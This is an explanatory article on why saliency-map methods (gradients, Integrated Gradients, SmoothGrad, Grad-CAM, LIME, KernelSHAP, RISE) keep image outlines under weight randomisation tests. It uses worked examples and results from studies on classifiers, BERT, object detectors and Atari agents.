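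The pictures support the explanation better than the SSIM does, because noise alone lowers the SSIM and averaged gradients are noisier without the input factor. The rank correlation, evidently the signed version, fell to about zero after the first randomisation step with or without that factor.

Kokhlikyan and colleagues then ran a test on text, using BERT, a language model they had trained further to label sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. BERT represents each token (a word or part of a word) as a long list of numbers, called an embedding. Integrated Gradients scores every number in the list, and the token's score is the sum of those scores.

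On text, both versions changed completely after randomisation, with a median cosine similarity of about zero. Kokhlikyan and colleagues attribute this to embeddings having no visible structure like the outline of a bird, and to positive and negative scores within a token partly cancelling when added up. Text also has no equivalent of a black background. With random gradients, the typical size of a token's total score is proportional to the vector length of its embedding. If all the tokens have embeddings of similar length, multiplying by the input gives them totals of similar typical size.

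They conclude that the maps are more sensitive to randomisation for text than for images. Their measures only partly support this, because they used SSIM for images and cosine similarity, which takes account of signs, for text. They also calculated rank correlation for both, and the median was close to zero in each case. The clear difference is in how the maps look. They advise comparing maps with and without the input factor, which shows how much of the visible structure comes from the image.

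### Why multiply at all?

The gradient and its product with the input measure different things. Ancona and colleagues illustrate this with two investments, where the capital after ten years is $1.05x_1+10x_2$. Someone deciding where to put the next dollar needs the gradient, which is almost ten times as large for the second investment. Someone who invested $100,000 in the first and $1,000 in the second, and wants to know where the final capital came from, needs to multiply each gradient by the amount invested. The first investment contributed $105,000 and the second $10,000.

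The products also add up. With Integrated Gradients, the scores of all the pixels sum to the difference between the logit of the image and the logit of the baseline, a property called completeness:

$$\sum_i R_i = S(x)-S(\bar x)$$

If we brighten an image from black to its full values in 100 equal steps, pixel $i$ rises by $x_i/100$ in each step. The logit changes by approximately the sum, over all pixels, of $x_i/100$ times the current derivative with respect to that pixel. Adding up the 100 changes gives the whole change in the logit. Integrated Gradients adds up the same products separately for each pixel to get its score. The factor $x_i$ is the total change in the pixel's value, so without it the scores would no longer sum to the change in the logit.

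According to *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023), completeness gives the size and sign of a score their meaning. Sundararajan and colleagues consider completeness particularly valuable when people use the model's output as a number, such as an insurance premium, and not just to pick the top class.

Completeness and several other requirements together single out Integrated Gradients, and different sets of requirements lead to the same method. Sarpong and Commey take this as support for the method but note that each proof fixes the class of methods and the path in advance. The user also has to choose a baseline. In the six-pixel example, for the linear model with weights $u$, replacing the black baseline with a white one changes the input factors to −1, −1, −0.9, −0.2, −0.1 and −0.3. The three darkest pixels now get the largest scores, although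 the model and image haven't changed.

Completeness also guarantees only the sum of the scores. Ancona and colleagues prove that unless the model behaves linearly, none of these methods can correctly predict the effect of removing every possible set of pixels. Numerical errors can make even the sum wrong. Kokhlikyan and colleagues measured infidelity, which for ordinary Integrated Gradients should be zero if the scores add up exactly. Infidelity was 2.8 for the trained Inception network and about 12.7 million midway through the cascade. They suggest that the randomised network was less smooth, which made the computed average of the gradients less accurate.

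A random network's scores can satisfy completeness just as well as a trained network's. In a linear model with random weights, a black pixel contributes nothing compared with a black baseline, and bright pixels tend to contribute more. A map that shows the outline of a bird is therefore correct about this model. But almost any set of weights would produce the outline, so it isn't evidence that the model learned anything about birds.

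### Competition between classes

Gupta and Arora tried to remove the shared outline while keeping the input factor. They started with gradient × input maps of a handwritten 3, in which the 3 was clearly visible for every digit class and many pixels had positive scores for several classes. They reasoned that a pixel with a higher score for another class is poor evidence for the chosen one.

The competition between classes sets a pixel's score to zero unless the chosen class (for example, "cat" in a network with three classes) has the highest positive score or the lowest negative score at that pixel.

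| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 6 | 2 | −2 | −1 | 5 |
| Dog | 3 | 4 | −1 | −3 | 3 |
| Car | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Cat after competition | 6 | 0 | −2 | 0 | 4 |

Cat loses pixel 2 because dog has a higher positive score there, and pixel 4 because dog has a more negative score there. The comparison relies on completeness, which puts each class's scores on the same scale as its logit. But the new map is not complete, since its scores add up to 4 and cat's logit is 5.

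The input factor at a given pixel is the same for every class, so it cannot affect which class wins. A bright pixel is no more likely to survive than a dark one. Brightness still affects the size of the surviving scores, and black pixels remain at zero.

Gupta and Arora give a survival rate of $1/k$ for random weights and $k$ classes, but this counts only the scores that survive because the chosen class has the highest score. A score also survives if it is negative and the lowest of any class, so the rate is closer to $2/k$. With 1,000 classes, about 300 of a photograph's 150,528 scores would survive, and the map would look blank. With ten classes, a fifth of the scores on a digit would survive, which may be enough to suggest its shape.

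In a trained network, the chosen class usually has a much higher logit than the others, often two to four times as high according to Gupta and Arora. Its scores therefore add up to more and win more pixels. The classes may also rely on different pixels. If two classes each concentrate their scores on a fifth of the image, and the two sets of pixels are unrelated, the classes compete over only 4 per cent of the image.

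When Gupta and Arora randomised any single layer of VGG-19, including the output layer, the competitive map of a bird went almost blank, but gradient × input still showed the bird. On VGG-16, adding competition to LRP removed much, but not all, of the bird's structure. They also trained a network on shuffled MNIST labels until it had memorised more than 98 per cent of them. For this network, gradient × input still showed a 3, but the competitive map did not. They presented maps for a few images and reported no similarity measurements.

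The competition can also remove real evidence. ImageNet's 1,000 classes include many dog breeds, and a terrier's fur may raise the logits of dozens of them. If the fur raises another breed's logit slightly more than the terrier's, the fur disappears from the terrier's map, even though it helped the network rule out every class that isn't a dog.

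## Why can gradient maps and Grad-CAM still show outlines?

The plain gradient and Grad-CAM passed the 2018 test, but their maps of a random network can still show outlines because convolution followed by a ReLU marks edges even when the filters are untrained. To pass, a method only has to produce a different map once the weights are random. For example, a map that shifts from a bird's head to its whole body has changed, even though it still looks like a bird.

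### One filter at an edge

Adebayo and colleagues show how edges get into the gradient with a very small network. It slides one filter of 3 by 3 weights over a grey image, applies the ReLU and adds up the results:

$$f(x)=\sum_{i,j}\max\big((w*x)_{ij},\,0\big)$$

A small change to one pixel affects up to nine terms of this sum, one for each position at which the filter covers the pixel. Each term multiplies the pixel by a different weight. Terms that the ReLU has set to zero don't respond, so the gradient is the sum of the weights that belong to active positions:

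$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_{ij}}=\sum_{k=-1}^{1}\sum_{l=-1}^{1}a_{i+k,\,j+l}\;w_{kl}$$

Here $a$ is 1 where the ReLU is active and 0 elsewhere. Image brightness affects the map only by determining which neighbours are active.

Take a filter with arbitrary weights:

$$w=\begin{pmatrix}2&-1&1\\0&3&-4\\-1&1&-2\end{pmatrix}$$

Suppose the image is dark on the left (1) and bright on the right (3), with a vertical boundary. Every row is the same, so only the filter's column totals matter, which are 1, 3 and −5. Convolution, as defined mathematically, flips the filter before sliding it, so the output at each pixel is the value to its right, plus three times its own value, minus five times the value to its left. The table shows eight columns from the middle of a wide image.

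| Column | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Filter output | −1 | −1 | −1 | 1 | 7 | −3 | −3 | −3 |
| Active | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gradient | 0 | 0 | −5 | −2 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

A pixel in column 4, for example, affects the active outputs in columns 4 and 5, with weights of 3 and −5, so its gradient is −2.

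In a flat area, the filter output is the brightness times the sum of the nine weights. The ReLUs there are either all active, which makes the gradient equal to that sum, or all inactive, which makes it zero. In the example, the dark and bright areas both get zero, so the map shows the boundary but not the difference in brightness. If we reverse the sign of every weight, the flat areas get 1 and columns 3 to 6 get −4, −1, 5 and 2, so the map still shows the boundary.

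Some filters do not mark the boundary. If all nine weights are positive, every output is positive and the map is uniformly grey. With normally distributed random weights, only about 22 per cent of filters mark the boundary between 1 and 3, and even extreme contrast raises this to at most 37.5 per cent. But a layer of 64 random filters typically contains about 14 that mark the boundary, so almost any random layer can show it. Many classifiers also centre pixel values on zero. If the dark side is then negative and the bright side positive, each filter is active on only one side, so every filter marks the boundary.

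The small network adds up its outputs, so every position gets the same backward signal. Random fully connected layers send each position its own random signal, which turns the gradient into noise. ResNet-50 is closer to the small network because its average-pooling layer sends the same signal to every position of the last convolutional layer. This may help explain why the plain gradient map changed less under randomisation on ResNet-50 than on VGG-16 in the 2026 comparison, although the two networks also differ in other ways. Adebayo and colleagues suggest only that something similar may happen in networks with many convolutional layers.

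### What an untrained network already computes

Researchers had noticed years earlier that convolutional networks pick up image structure without training. In 2009, a linear classifier recognised 53 per cent of the objects in a photograph collection from the outputs of random filters, and 54.2 per cent from the outputs of trained filters. Saxe, Koh and colleagues (2011) tried to explain why the random filters did almost as well in *On Random Weights and Unsupervised Feature Learning*.

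In a network that squares a filter's outputs and adds up neighbouring ones, a regular pattern of stripes is provably close to the input that produces the strongest response. This holds for any filter, including a random one. The filter's strongest frequency sets the width and direction of the stripes, and shifting them sideways does not change the response.

To test whether convolution mattered, Saxe and colleagues built networks with a different random filter at every position. The convolutional versions were more accurate by 3.8 percentage points on one set of images and 1.5 on another. Training still helped, as the best trained network reached 59.5 per cent on greyscale CIFAR-10 pictures and the best random one reached 53.2 per cent.

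In *Deep Image Prior*, Ulyanov, Vedaldi and Lempitsky (2017) found a related effect in networks that generate images. They started with random weights and adjusted them until the network reproduced a single picture. The network learned a natural photograph much faster than the same photograph with its pixels shuffled, so stopping the fitting early could remove noise from a damaged photograph. *Denoising and Regularization via Exploiting the Structural Bias of Convolutional Generators* (2019) later proved that this method of removing noise works for a simple network of the same kind. These networks are fitted to the picture and are not classifiers, so they are only indirect evidence about saliency maps.

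*A Random CNN Sees Objects* (Cao and Wu, 2021) is the study closest to saliency maps. Cao and Wu added up all the feature maps (the filters' outputs) in the last layer of ResNet-50 and marked the positions where the total was above average. They counted an object as found if the overlap between the resulting box and the correct one was at least half of their combined area. A trained network found 51.9 per cent of the objects in ImageNet photographs, and one with random weights found 48.2 per cent. This small gap is less striking than it looks because many of the photographs show one large object, so a box around the whole image would often count as correct.

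Cao and Wu suspect that backgrounds have less texture than objects, so ReLUs are more likely to switch off there over many layers. The random network's accuracy fell to 36.6 per cent when they replaced the ReLUs with the arctangent function, and to 41.3 per cent when they kept only the network's first stage. But a random network with softplus, a smooth version of the ReLU that never reaches zero, scored 51.0 per cent. So the background doesn't have to switch off completely to produce the effect. It may be enough that the function compresses negative values much more than positive ones.

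Herdt, Schmidt and colleagues (2024) found that the architecture has a small effect on the maps. They made DeepLIFT maps at an early layer of ResNet34, then deleted pixels from the image, starting with the highest-scoring ones. Maps from a completely randomised network did slightly better on this test than maps of pure noise, but considerably worse than maps made with trained weights.

### SmoothGrad averages away the noise but keeps the edges

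SmoothGrad averages the gradient over N noisy copies of the image:

$$E_{\text{SG}}(x)=\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^{N}\frac{\partial S(x+g_n)}{\partial x}$$

Here $S$ is the logit and $g_n$ is the noise added to copy $n$. In the one-filter network, averaging over many copies replaces each on-off value $a$ with the fraction of copies in which the ReLU is active. With a noise standard deviation of 0.5, that fraction is 37 per cent in the dark area, 63 and 99 per cent in the two columns at the boundary, and 16 per cent in the bright area. The averaged gradients for the eight columns are −0.4, −0.4, −1.7, −2.7, 2.8, 0.7, −0.2 and −0.2. The edge is softer but still clear, and the two flat areas now have slightly different values.

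SmoothGrad averages the gradients from noisy copies of the input, which removes only what changes from copy to copy. In a linear model the gradient is the same for every copy, so SmoothGrad returns exactly the plain gradient, as Adebayo and colleagues point out. In a deep network, averaging can make the maps from two networks more alike without making either map less dependent on the weights. Suppose 10 per cent of the variance in each plain gradient map comes from outlines that both networks share, 20 per cent from features specific to each network, and 70 per cent from noise that changes with every copy. The correlation between the two maps is then 0.10. Averaging 20 copies cuts the noise from 70 to 3.5 per cent of the original variance, and the correlation rises to 10/33.5, or about 0.30.

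This fits the 2026 comparison, in which SmoothGrad had a higher rank correlation than the plain gradient on every network.

The complete cascade from *FedXCrop*, on the small classifier MobileNetV2, gives these mean rank correlations with the original map:

| Layers randomised so far | SmoothGrad | Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|
| Classifying layer | 0.746 | 0.392 |
| and block 18 | 0.808 | 0.365 |
| and blocks 14–17 | 0.321 | 0.291 |
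| and blocks 10–13 | 0.234 | 0.145 |
| and blocks 6–9 | 0.202 | 0.178 |
| and blocks 0–5 (whole network) | 0.256 | 0.177 |

According to *FedXCrop*, low-level image structure determines much of the SmoothGrad map, independently of what the classifier learned. The table only partly supports this. When the whole network was random, the image and architecture alone gave a correlation of about 0.26. The correlation of 0.81 after two steps also depended on trained weights, because it fell sharply when blocks 14 to 17 were randomised.

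The final 0.26 may be specific to these pictures. All 40 images showed apple leaves against uniform backgrounds, so two maps that only separated leaf from background would correlate. The maps also contained only absolute values, which hide changes of sign. The study did not test the plain gradient, so it can't show how much of the similarity came from averaging.

The result affects how we should interpret SmoothGrad's apparent success with diseased tissue. Its highest-scoring pixel fell on a lesion in 61.6 per cent of the diseased leaves, compared with 32.0 per cent for Grad-CAM and about 16 per cent by chance. Lesions contrast strongly in colour and texture, so a method that responds to edges would often hit them too.

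### Grad-CAM mixes feature maps

Grad-CAM starts from the feature maps of the last convolutional layer. Let $A^k_{ij}$ be the value of feature map $k$ at position $(i,j)$, and let $Z$ be the number of positions. Grad-CAM gives each feature map one weight, the average derivative of the logit across the map, then adds up the weighted maps and removes negative totals:

$$\alpha_k=\frac1Z\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial S}{\partial A^k_{ij}},\qquad M_{ij}=\max\Big(\sum_k\alpha_k A^k_{ij},\;0\Big)$$

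Software then enlarges the map $M$ to the size of the image.

Suppose a network has two feature maps with four positions each. One responds to a bird's head, with values 4, 1, 0 and 0, and the other to a branch, with values 0, 0, 2 and 3. If the trained weights for "junco" are 1 and −0.5, the weighted sum is 4, 1, −1 and −1.5. Grad-CAM sets negative values to zero, so the saliency map is 4, 1, 0 and 0, which highlights the head. Randomising the output layer might change the weights to −0.3 and 0.8. The saliency map would then be 0, 0, 1.6 and 2.4, which highlights the branch instead. It still follows the shape of a real object because the trained feature maps are unchanged.

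Random weights also favour positions with strong activations. If the weights are independent normal draws with mean zero and standard deviation $s$, the average score at a position is

$$\mathbb E[M_{ij}]=\frac{s}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\sqrt{\sum_k (A^k_{ij})^2}$$

A position with activations of 3 and 4 gets, on average, five times the score of one with 0.6 and 0.8. This can explain why Grad-CAM kept a correlation of 0.392 in the crop study after the first step. In MobileNetV2, only average pooling and one linear layer follow the last feature maps, so randomising the linear layer replaces the weights $\alpha_k$ but doesn't change the feature maps. The correlation was well below 1 because a single set of random weights can give the branch a higher score than the bird, as in the example.

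When the lower layers are random too, the feature maps come from random filters, but they still respond more strongly to some parts of the image than to others. Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024), in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, prove this for a network with one convolutional layer, max-pooling and a linear output layer. They set all the output weights for the lower half of the feature maps to zero, so that this part of the image cannot affect the logit. With more than 20 filters and normally distributed random weights, the expected Grad-CAM score at a position is still at least

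$$\frac{V-20}{\sqrt V}\,\sqrt{\frac{h'w'}{16\pi}}\;\frac{\tau^2}{hw}\,\lVert m\rVert$$

Here $V$ is the number of filters, $\tau$ is the standard deviation of the weights, and $hw$ and $h'w'$ are the numbers of positions before and after pooling. The last factor is the length of the image patch $m$ as a vector, so the lower bound doubles if the patch is twice as bright. The bound also applies to the hidden half, because Grad-CAM uses the same weight $\alpha_k$ for a feature map's whole area. A filter that matters in the upper half therefore raises the saliency wherever it responds in the lower half.

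The same thing happened after training. Taimeskhanov and colleagues trained a modified VGG-16 that could not use the bottom 54 rows of the image, about a quarter of its area. Its top five predictions included the correct class for 87.0 per cent of the ImageNet test photographs. Grad-CAM still highlighted objects in those rows. HiResCAM, which weights each position separately, does not have this flaw.

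The theorem is compatible with Grad-CAM's low correlations after full randomisation. Under the theorem, the maps of random networks tend to follow bright areas, while the trained map may follow a head or a wing, so both can trace parts of the image and still have little in common. Random weights also change how the feature maps are combined. Cao and Wu tested CAM, the predecessor of Grad-CAM, which weights the feature maps by the output layer's weights for the class. With random weights, its accuracy at finding objects fell from 52.9 to 33.8 per cent, although the unweighted sum of the feature maps had lost less than four points.

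### Why SSIM favours coarse maps

Grad-CAM's SSIM scores were high in the 2018 experiments partly because its maps were enlarged. The crop study's Grad-CAM maps had 7 by 7 values, which software stretched to 224 by 224 pixels, so neighbouring values were 32 pixels apart. Adebayo and colleagues computed SSIM in windows only 5 pixels wide. An enlarged map is almost flat in a window that small, and SSIM treats two flat patches as having the same structure.

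For example, suppose neighbouring values in two maps are 0.4 and 0.6, but one map gets brighter towards the right and the other towards the bottom. The covariance in the window is zero, so the maps share no structure there. But with the usual constant for scores between 0 and 1 ($k_2$ = 0.0009), the structure factor is about 0.85, compared with about 0.01 for two unrelated maps of fine noise with a standard deviation of 0.2. The brightness factor can still lower Grad-CAM's SSIM where one map is bright and the other dark, but the score will be close to 1 over large areas where both are dark.

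### The same method on three object detectors

An object detector finds objects in a picture and draws a box around each. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors*, Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues (2023) ran the weight randomisation test on the detectors EfficientDet-D0, SSD512 and Faster R-CNN. They tested guided backpropagation and Integrated Gradients, each with and without SmoothGrad, but not Grad-CAM. They scored how the maps for 15 images changed, using six visual criteria, such as whether the random network's map looked like the output of an edge detector. The highest possible score was 7.

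Guided backpropagation scored 7 on EfficientDet-D0, 5 on SSD512 and 1 on Faster R-CNN. Integrated Gradients scored 7, 5 and 5 on the same three models, in that order. Adding SmoothGrad changed none of these scores.

Guided backpropagation got a perfect score on EfficientDet-D0 because that network has no ReLUs. The method differs from the plain gradient only at ReLUs, so on this network the two are identical. The score is therefore a result about the plain gradient and does not contradict the earlier failures of guided backpropagation.

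On Faster R-CNN, the random network's guided backpropagation maps showed a checkerboard pattern, which kept the SSIM high even when the pattern's centre moved. Padmanabhan and colleagues do not identify its source, but Herdt and colleagues describe one way such patterns arise. Many networks shrink their feature maps by moving a filter two pixels at a time. If the filter has 2 by 2 weights, each pixel is multiplied by only one of them. With the weights 1, 1, 1 and −1 and no ReLU, every 2 by 2 block of pixels has those same four values as its gradients, whatever the image shows.

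Randomising the weights changes the values in the grid pattern but not its spacing. A 3 by 3 filter that moves two pixels at a time covers some pixels once, some twice and some four times. Pixels covered four times tend to have larger gradients under any random weights, so the maps of two unrelated networks can share the same grid. The grid comes from the architecture alone and is unrelated to edges in the image.

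Padmanabhan and colleagues conclude that a detector's design matters more than the choice of saliency method. Their scores are subjective, though, and they report in one place that all the methods pass the weight randomisation test but in another that Faster R-CNN fails it. The example of guided backpropagation on a network without ReLUs is more convincing because it follows from the method's definition and doesn't depend on how anyone scored 15 images.

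## Why do perturbation methods keep outlines that the model never drew?

Perturbation methods set the shapes of the regions they cover before the model processes any altered image, and those shapes appear in the map. LIME and KernelSHAP use a segmentation algorithm that divides the image along its visible edges, so their maps show those edges regardless of what the model computes.

Perturbation methods have an advantage over guided backpropagation because they depend only on a model's outputs, not on how it is built. For example, $f(x)=x$ and $g(x)=\mathrm{ReLU}(x)-\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$ give the same output for every $x$. At $x=-2$, guided backpropagation returns 1 for $f$, which has no ReLU, and 0 for $g$, because it discards the negative signal at the only active ReLU. Replacing the input with 0 changes the output from −2 to 0 in both. If two models give the same outputs for every altered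 image, a perturbation method gives them the same scores, apart from random variation when it draws new alterations each time.

### How the four methods work

Occlusion scores each position of a sliding patch by how far the output drops when the patch covers it.

RISE covers many areas at once. It draws a coarse grid, switches each cell on with probability $p$, and enlarges the grid to the size of the image with smooth transitions between cells. Multiplying the image by this mask darkens the areas that are off. After $N$ masks $M_1,\dots,M_N$, the score of pixel $\lambda$ is

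$$S(\lambda)=\frac{1}{pN}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f(x\odot M_i)\,M_i(\lambda)$$

Here $f$ is the model's output and $\odot$ is pixel-by-pixel multiplication. A pixel's score is roughly the average output over the masks that left that pixel visible.

LIME covers random combinations of superpixels. It then fits a linear model in which each superpixel is 1 if visible and 0 if covered, giving more weight to combinations that resemble the original image. Each pixel's score is the coefficient of its superpixel.

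KernelSHAP uses different weights to approximate Shapley values. A superpixel's Shapley value is the average change in the output from uncovering it, across all possible orders of uncovering the superpixels.

For the 2026 comparison, Zimmermann and colleagues cut each photograph into about 80 superpixels with SLIC, an algorithm that groups neighbouring pixels of similar colour. These can be covered in about $10^{24}$ combinations, of which LIME sampled 1,000 and KernelSHAP about 2,200. LIME filled each covered superpixel with its own mean colour, while KernelSHAP used the mean colour of the whole image.

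In all four methods, the model contributes one number per altered image, and the method or its user supplies everything else.

### Three superpixels and two models

Suppose an image is a row of six pixels, and a segmentation algorithm divides it into sky, bird and branch segments of two pixels each. The table gives the outputs of a trained model and a random one for all eight combinations of these segments.

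| Visible superpixels | Trained model | Random model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0.50 |
| Sky | 1 | 0.52 |
| Bird | 7 | 0.51 |
| Branch | 2 | 0.53 |
| Sky and bird | 7 | 0.53 |
| Sky and branch | 2 | 0.55 |
| Bird and branch | 10 | 0.54 |
| All three | 10 | 0.56 |

If every combination has equal weight, a superpixel's LIME coefficient is the average output with it visible minus the average output with it covered. For the bird in the trained model, that is 8.5 − 1.5 = 7. KernelSHAP also gives 7, because it averages the 6 that the bird adds when uncovered before the branch and the 8 that it adds when uncovered afterwards.

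The trained model's map is 0, 0, 7, 7, 2, 2, and the random model's is 0.02, 0.02, 0.01, 0.01, 0.03, 0.03. The bird goes from the highest score to the lowest, and the rank correlation is −0.5. But both maps change value in the same two places, between pixels 2 and 3 and between pixels 4 and 5. A boundary would disappear only if the new weights gave the superpixels on either side exactly the same score.

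HOG similarity is particularly sensitive to these boundaries. The usual implementation ignores whether a step goes up or down, and it scales each edge by the edge strength in its neighbourhood. A step from 0 to 7 and a step from 0.02 to 0.01 can therefore count as the same edge.

The superpixels explain why LIME and KernelSHAP kept a HOG similarity of about 0.86 on VGG-16 and ViT-B/16 after full randomisation, although their rank correlations were only 0.075 to 0.257. Zimmermann and colleagues also attribute the HOG values to the superpixels. KernelSHAP on VGG-16 had the lowest rank correlation of the four cases but the highest HOG similarity, so HOG similarity evidently does not measure how much of the ranking survived.

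Some of the ranking probably survived. With 80 unrelated scores, the rank correlation for a single image would typically be about 0.11 away from zero, but an average over 565 images should be much closer to zero.

The fill colour may be responsible. Filling a patch of clear sky with its own mean colour hardly changes the image, so LIME gives that patch a score near zero whatever the network's weights. The fill leaves four pixels with the values 5, 5, 5, 5 unchanged, but it turns 2, 8, 3, 7 into all 5s. Only textured superpixels can therefore get large scores, whichever network is used. With KernelSHAP, superpixels that match the image's mean colour would score near zero instead. LIME did keep more of its ranking than KernelSHAP on both networks, but the two methods also differ in how they weight samples and how many they use, so the fill colour is only a possible explanation.

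Superpixels can also make a method look better at locating objects. In one of the tests on ViT-B/16, a map scored a hit if its highest-scoring pixel lay on the object, and KernelSHAP did best, with hits on 96.1 per cent of the images. All the pixels in its top superpixel tie for the highest score, and only one of them had to lie on the object for a hit. When Zimmermann and colleagues instead picked one of the tied pixels at random, KernelSHAP fell behind one of their own methods.

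### RISE keeps a level, not an outline

RISE's masks do not follow the edges in the image, so its maps show soft blobs whose width depends on the grid. Its maps for different models look alike because they are all smooth, and they can score as nearly identical because they share a high average value.

The three-superpixel example shows this if we treat the superpixels as mask cells, set $p$ to 0.5 and use each combination once. A region's RISE score is then the model's average output when that region is visible. The scores for sky, bird and branch are 5, 8.5 and 6 with the trained model, and 0.54, 0.535 and 0.545 with the random one. Each score equals the model's average output over all eight combinations plus half the region's LIME coefficient. For the bird in the trained model, this is 5 + 7/2 = 8.5.

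RISE therefore ranks the regions exactly as LIME does. But the cosine similarity between the two models' maps is 0.97 for RISE and 0.48 for LIME. In RISE, the average output raises the scores of all three regions equally, so the two maps, treated as vectors, point in almost the same direction.

The same separation works for any set of masks. If $\bar f$ is the average output and $d_i$ is the amount by which the output for mask $i$ differs from it, then

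$$S(\lambda)=\bar f\,\frac{\bar M(\lambda)}{p}+\frac{1}{pN}\sum_{i=1}^{N} d_i\,M_i(\lambda)$$

Here $\bar M(\lambda)$ is the average mask value at the pixel, which is close to $p$. The first term is almost flat for every model, and only the second depends on which areas affect the output. If the scores in two maps vary independently around their means, with a standard deviation of $r$ times the mean, the cosine similarity is about $1/(1+r^2)$. For $r = 0.03$, this is about 0.999.

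*qZACH-ViT* reports an almost perfect cosine similarity between RISE maps made before and after randomising all the parameters of small vision transformers for medical images. The test used four images from each of seven data sets, with maps of 196 patches. Yet the order of the patches had changed completely. The rank correlation was −0.076, and the highest-scoring tenths of the two maps overlapped by 0.096, when chance would give about 0.10.

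The study's results show that Integrated Gradients was the most sensitive method on only two of the four measures, cosine similarity and a measure of divergence, despite the claim in its appendix that the method was the most sensitive on all four. On the other two measures, the highest-scoring tenths of the Integrated Gradients maps still overlapped by 0.225, more than twice as much as for RISE, and Grad-CAM's rank correlation was closer to zero than that of Integrated Gradients.

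The change in RISE's rankings after weight randomisation is weak evidence that its maps depended on what the networks had learned. Each map came from only 128 masks. On trained networks, RISE's scores had an average rank correlation of 0.011 with the effects of covering one patch at a time, compared with 0.001 for random scores. If the original maps were mostly sampling noise, their rankings would differ from the new ones even if the networks had not changed.

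### When the random model hardly responds

The random model in the example has outputs between 0.50 and 0.56, so covering the whole image barely changes its output. Its LIME map can still look as strong as the trained model's. LIME's coefficients are proportional to the variation in the outputs, so reducing that variation a thousandfold divides every score by a thousand, and rescaling the scores for display makes the map look the same as before. Reporting the range of outputs next to the map would show the difference.

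If a model's output is constant, every $d_i$ in the RISE formula is zero and the map shows only the average of the masks. This average varies slightly across the image. With $p=0.5$, the number of masks that leave a given cell visible typically differs from its expected value by about 9 per cent for 128 masks and 3 per cent for 1,000. Rescaling turns these chance differences into full-strength blobs. A tester who uses the same masks before and after randomisation would find some of the same blobs in both maps. Dividing each pixel's total by its actual mask coverage, instead of by $pN$, makes the constant model's map flat.

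LIME and KernelSHAP gave flat maps for the randomised ResNet-50, but the gradient map of the same network still varied from pixel to pixel. One possible reason is rounding. Networks usually use single-precision numbers, which hold about seven significant digits, so a change of 0.00000001 in a logit of 5 is lost. Every altered image then appears to have the same output. The backward pass calculates the derivative directly and can store a number that small, so rescaling the gradient map would reveal a response too weak to change the recorded output.

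Another possibility is that the methods used probabilities and the random network had very large logits. The softmax can then round a class's probability to exactly zero for every altered image, while the logit still varies.

### Perturbation maps for Atari agents

In *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, Huber, Limmer and André (2021) ran what they believed to be the first weight randomisation test of several perturbation methods. They trained networks to play Pac-Man, Breakout, Frostbite and Space Invaders. For each possible action, these networks return a q-value, an estimate of the future reward for taking that action.

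Huber and colleagues tested occlusion, RISE and LIME, along with two methods designed for game-playing networks. Noise Sensitivity blurs small circles of the screen, and SARFA gives high scores to areas that specifically affect the chosen action. They randomised the weights in a cascade from the output layer down to the lowest convolutional layer, using 1,000 game states per game. Like Sixt and colleagues, they allowed for reversed signs when they compared the maps.

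Most of the maps changed about as much as those of the best gradient and relevance methods in earlier studies. LIME's maps did well on rank correlation and SSIM but had a very high HOG similarity, the same pattern as in 2026. Huber and colleagues think the most likely cause is the hard edges between superpixels. They ran LIME with three segmentation algorithms that each divide the screen differently, so the outlines change with the algorithm but not with the network's weights.

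Noise Sensitivity was the other exception, because its maps changed little when the output layer became random. Its score for a circle is half the sum of the squared changes in all the q-values. Let $\Delta h$ be the change that blurring causes in the layer below the output, and let $W$ be the output layer's weights. The q-values then change by $W\Delta h$. If there are $k$ actions and the weights are independent random numbers with mean zero and standard deviation $s$, the average score is

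$$\mathbb E\left[\tfrac12\lVert W\Delta h\rVert^2\right]=\frac{k s^2}{2}\,\lVert\Delta h\rVert^2$$

On average, the random weights affect only the scale of the map. Its pattern depends on how strongly each circle changes the layer below. The trained model's map will look similar unless the trained weights respond to some kinds of change in that layer much more than to others.

Suppose blurring one circle changes the layer below by (3, 4) and blurring another changes it by (1, 0). If the two q-values simply copy that layer, the scores are 12.5 and 0.5. Replace the weights with the rows (0.6, −0.8) and (0.8, 0.6), and the scores are still 12.5 and 0.5. But the changes in the first q-value go from 3 and 1 to −1.4 and 0.6. (These weights preserve lengths exactly, while random weights do so only approximately and up to a common scale.)

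Huber and colleagues tested two possible causes separately. Covering the circles in black instead of blurring them made little difference. Scoring only the chosen action, as occlusion does, made the maps depend far more on the weights. A map computed only from a model's outputs may therefore not depend on every layer, because the method's designer decides how to combine those outputs.

The fill colour also strongly affected the results. In an insertion test, Huber and colleagues started with a fully covered screen and uncovered the pixels in order of their scores. With a good map, the q-value of the chosen action should rise quickly, which gives a large area under the curve. The table shows the average areas for Pac-Man, where results varied widely between game states.

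| Map | Screen covered in black | Screen covered in random noise |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion with black patches | 3.08 | 0.54 |
| Occlusion with grey patches | 0.32 | 2.98 |
| Random scores | 0.53 | 0.85 |

Each version of occlusion did clearly better than random scores with one kind of cover and worse than random with the other. Huber and colleagues conclude that a perturbation map shows only how sensitive a network is to one type of alteration.

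Most Atari games have a background close to black. A black patch over a black background changes nothing, so the q-value stays the same whatever the network's weights are. Only the characters, walls and other bright objects can stand out in the map, whether or not the network has learned to play.

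## Does the test measure what it is meant to measure?

An accurate saliency map can leave the same areas blank before and after randomisation, such as the black backgrounds of Atari games. The weight randomisation test counts this similarity against the method, even though those areas should be blank. A method can also pass the test when it should not, because its map can change for reasons that have little to do with what the network learned.

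Binder and colleagues started from a conflict between the weight randomisation test and a test that alters the image. Using 1,000 ImageNet photographs and the networks ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and EfficientNet-B0, they replaced the 30 patches with the highest average scores in each map, one after another, with blurred copies and recorded how far the predicted probability fell. If a map marks what the network uses, the probability should fall quickly. Guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP did substantially better on this test than the plain gradient, gradient × input and Integrated Gradients, but worse on the weight randomisation test.

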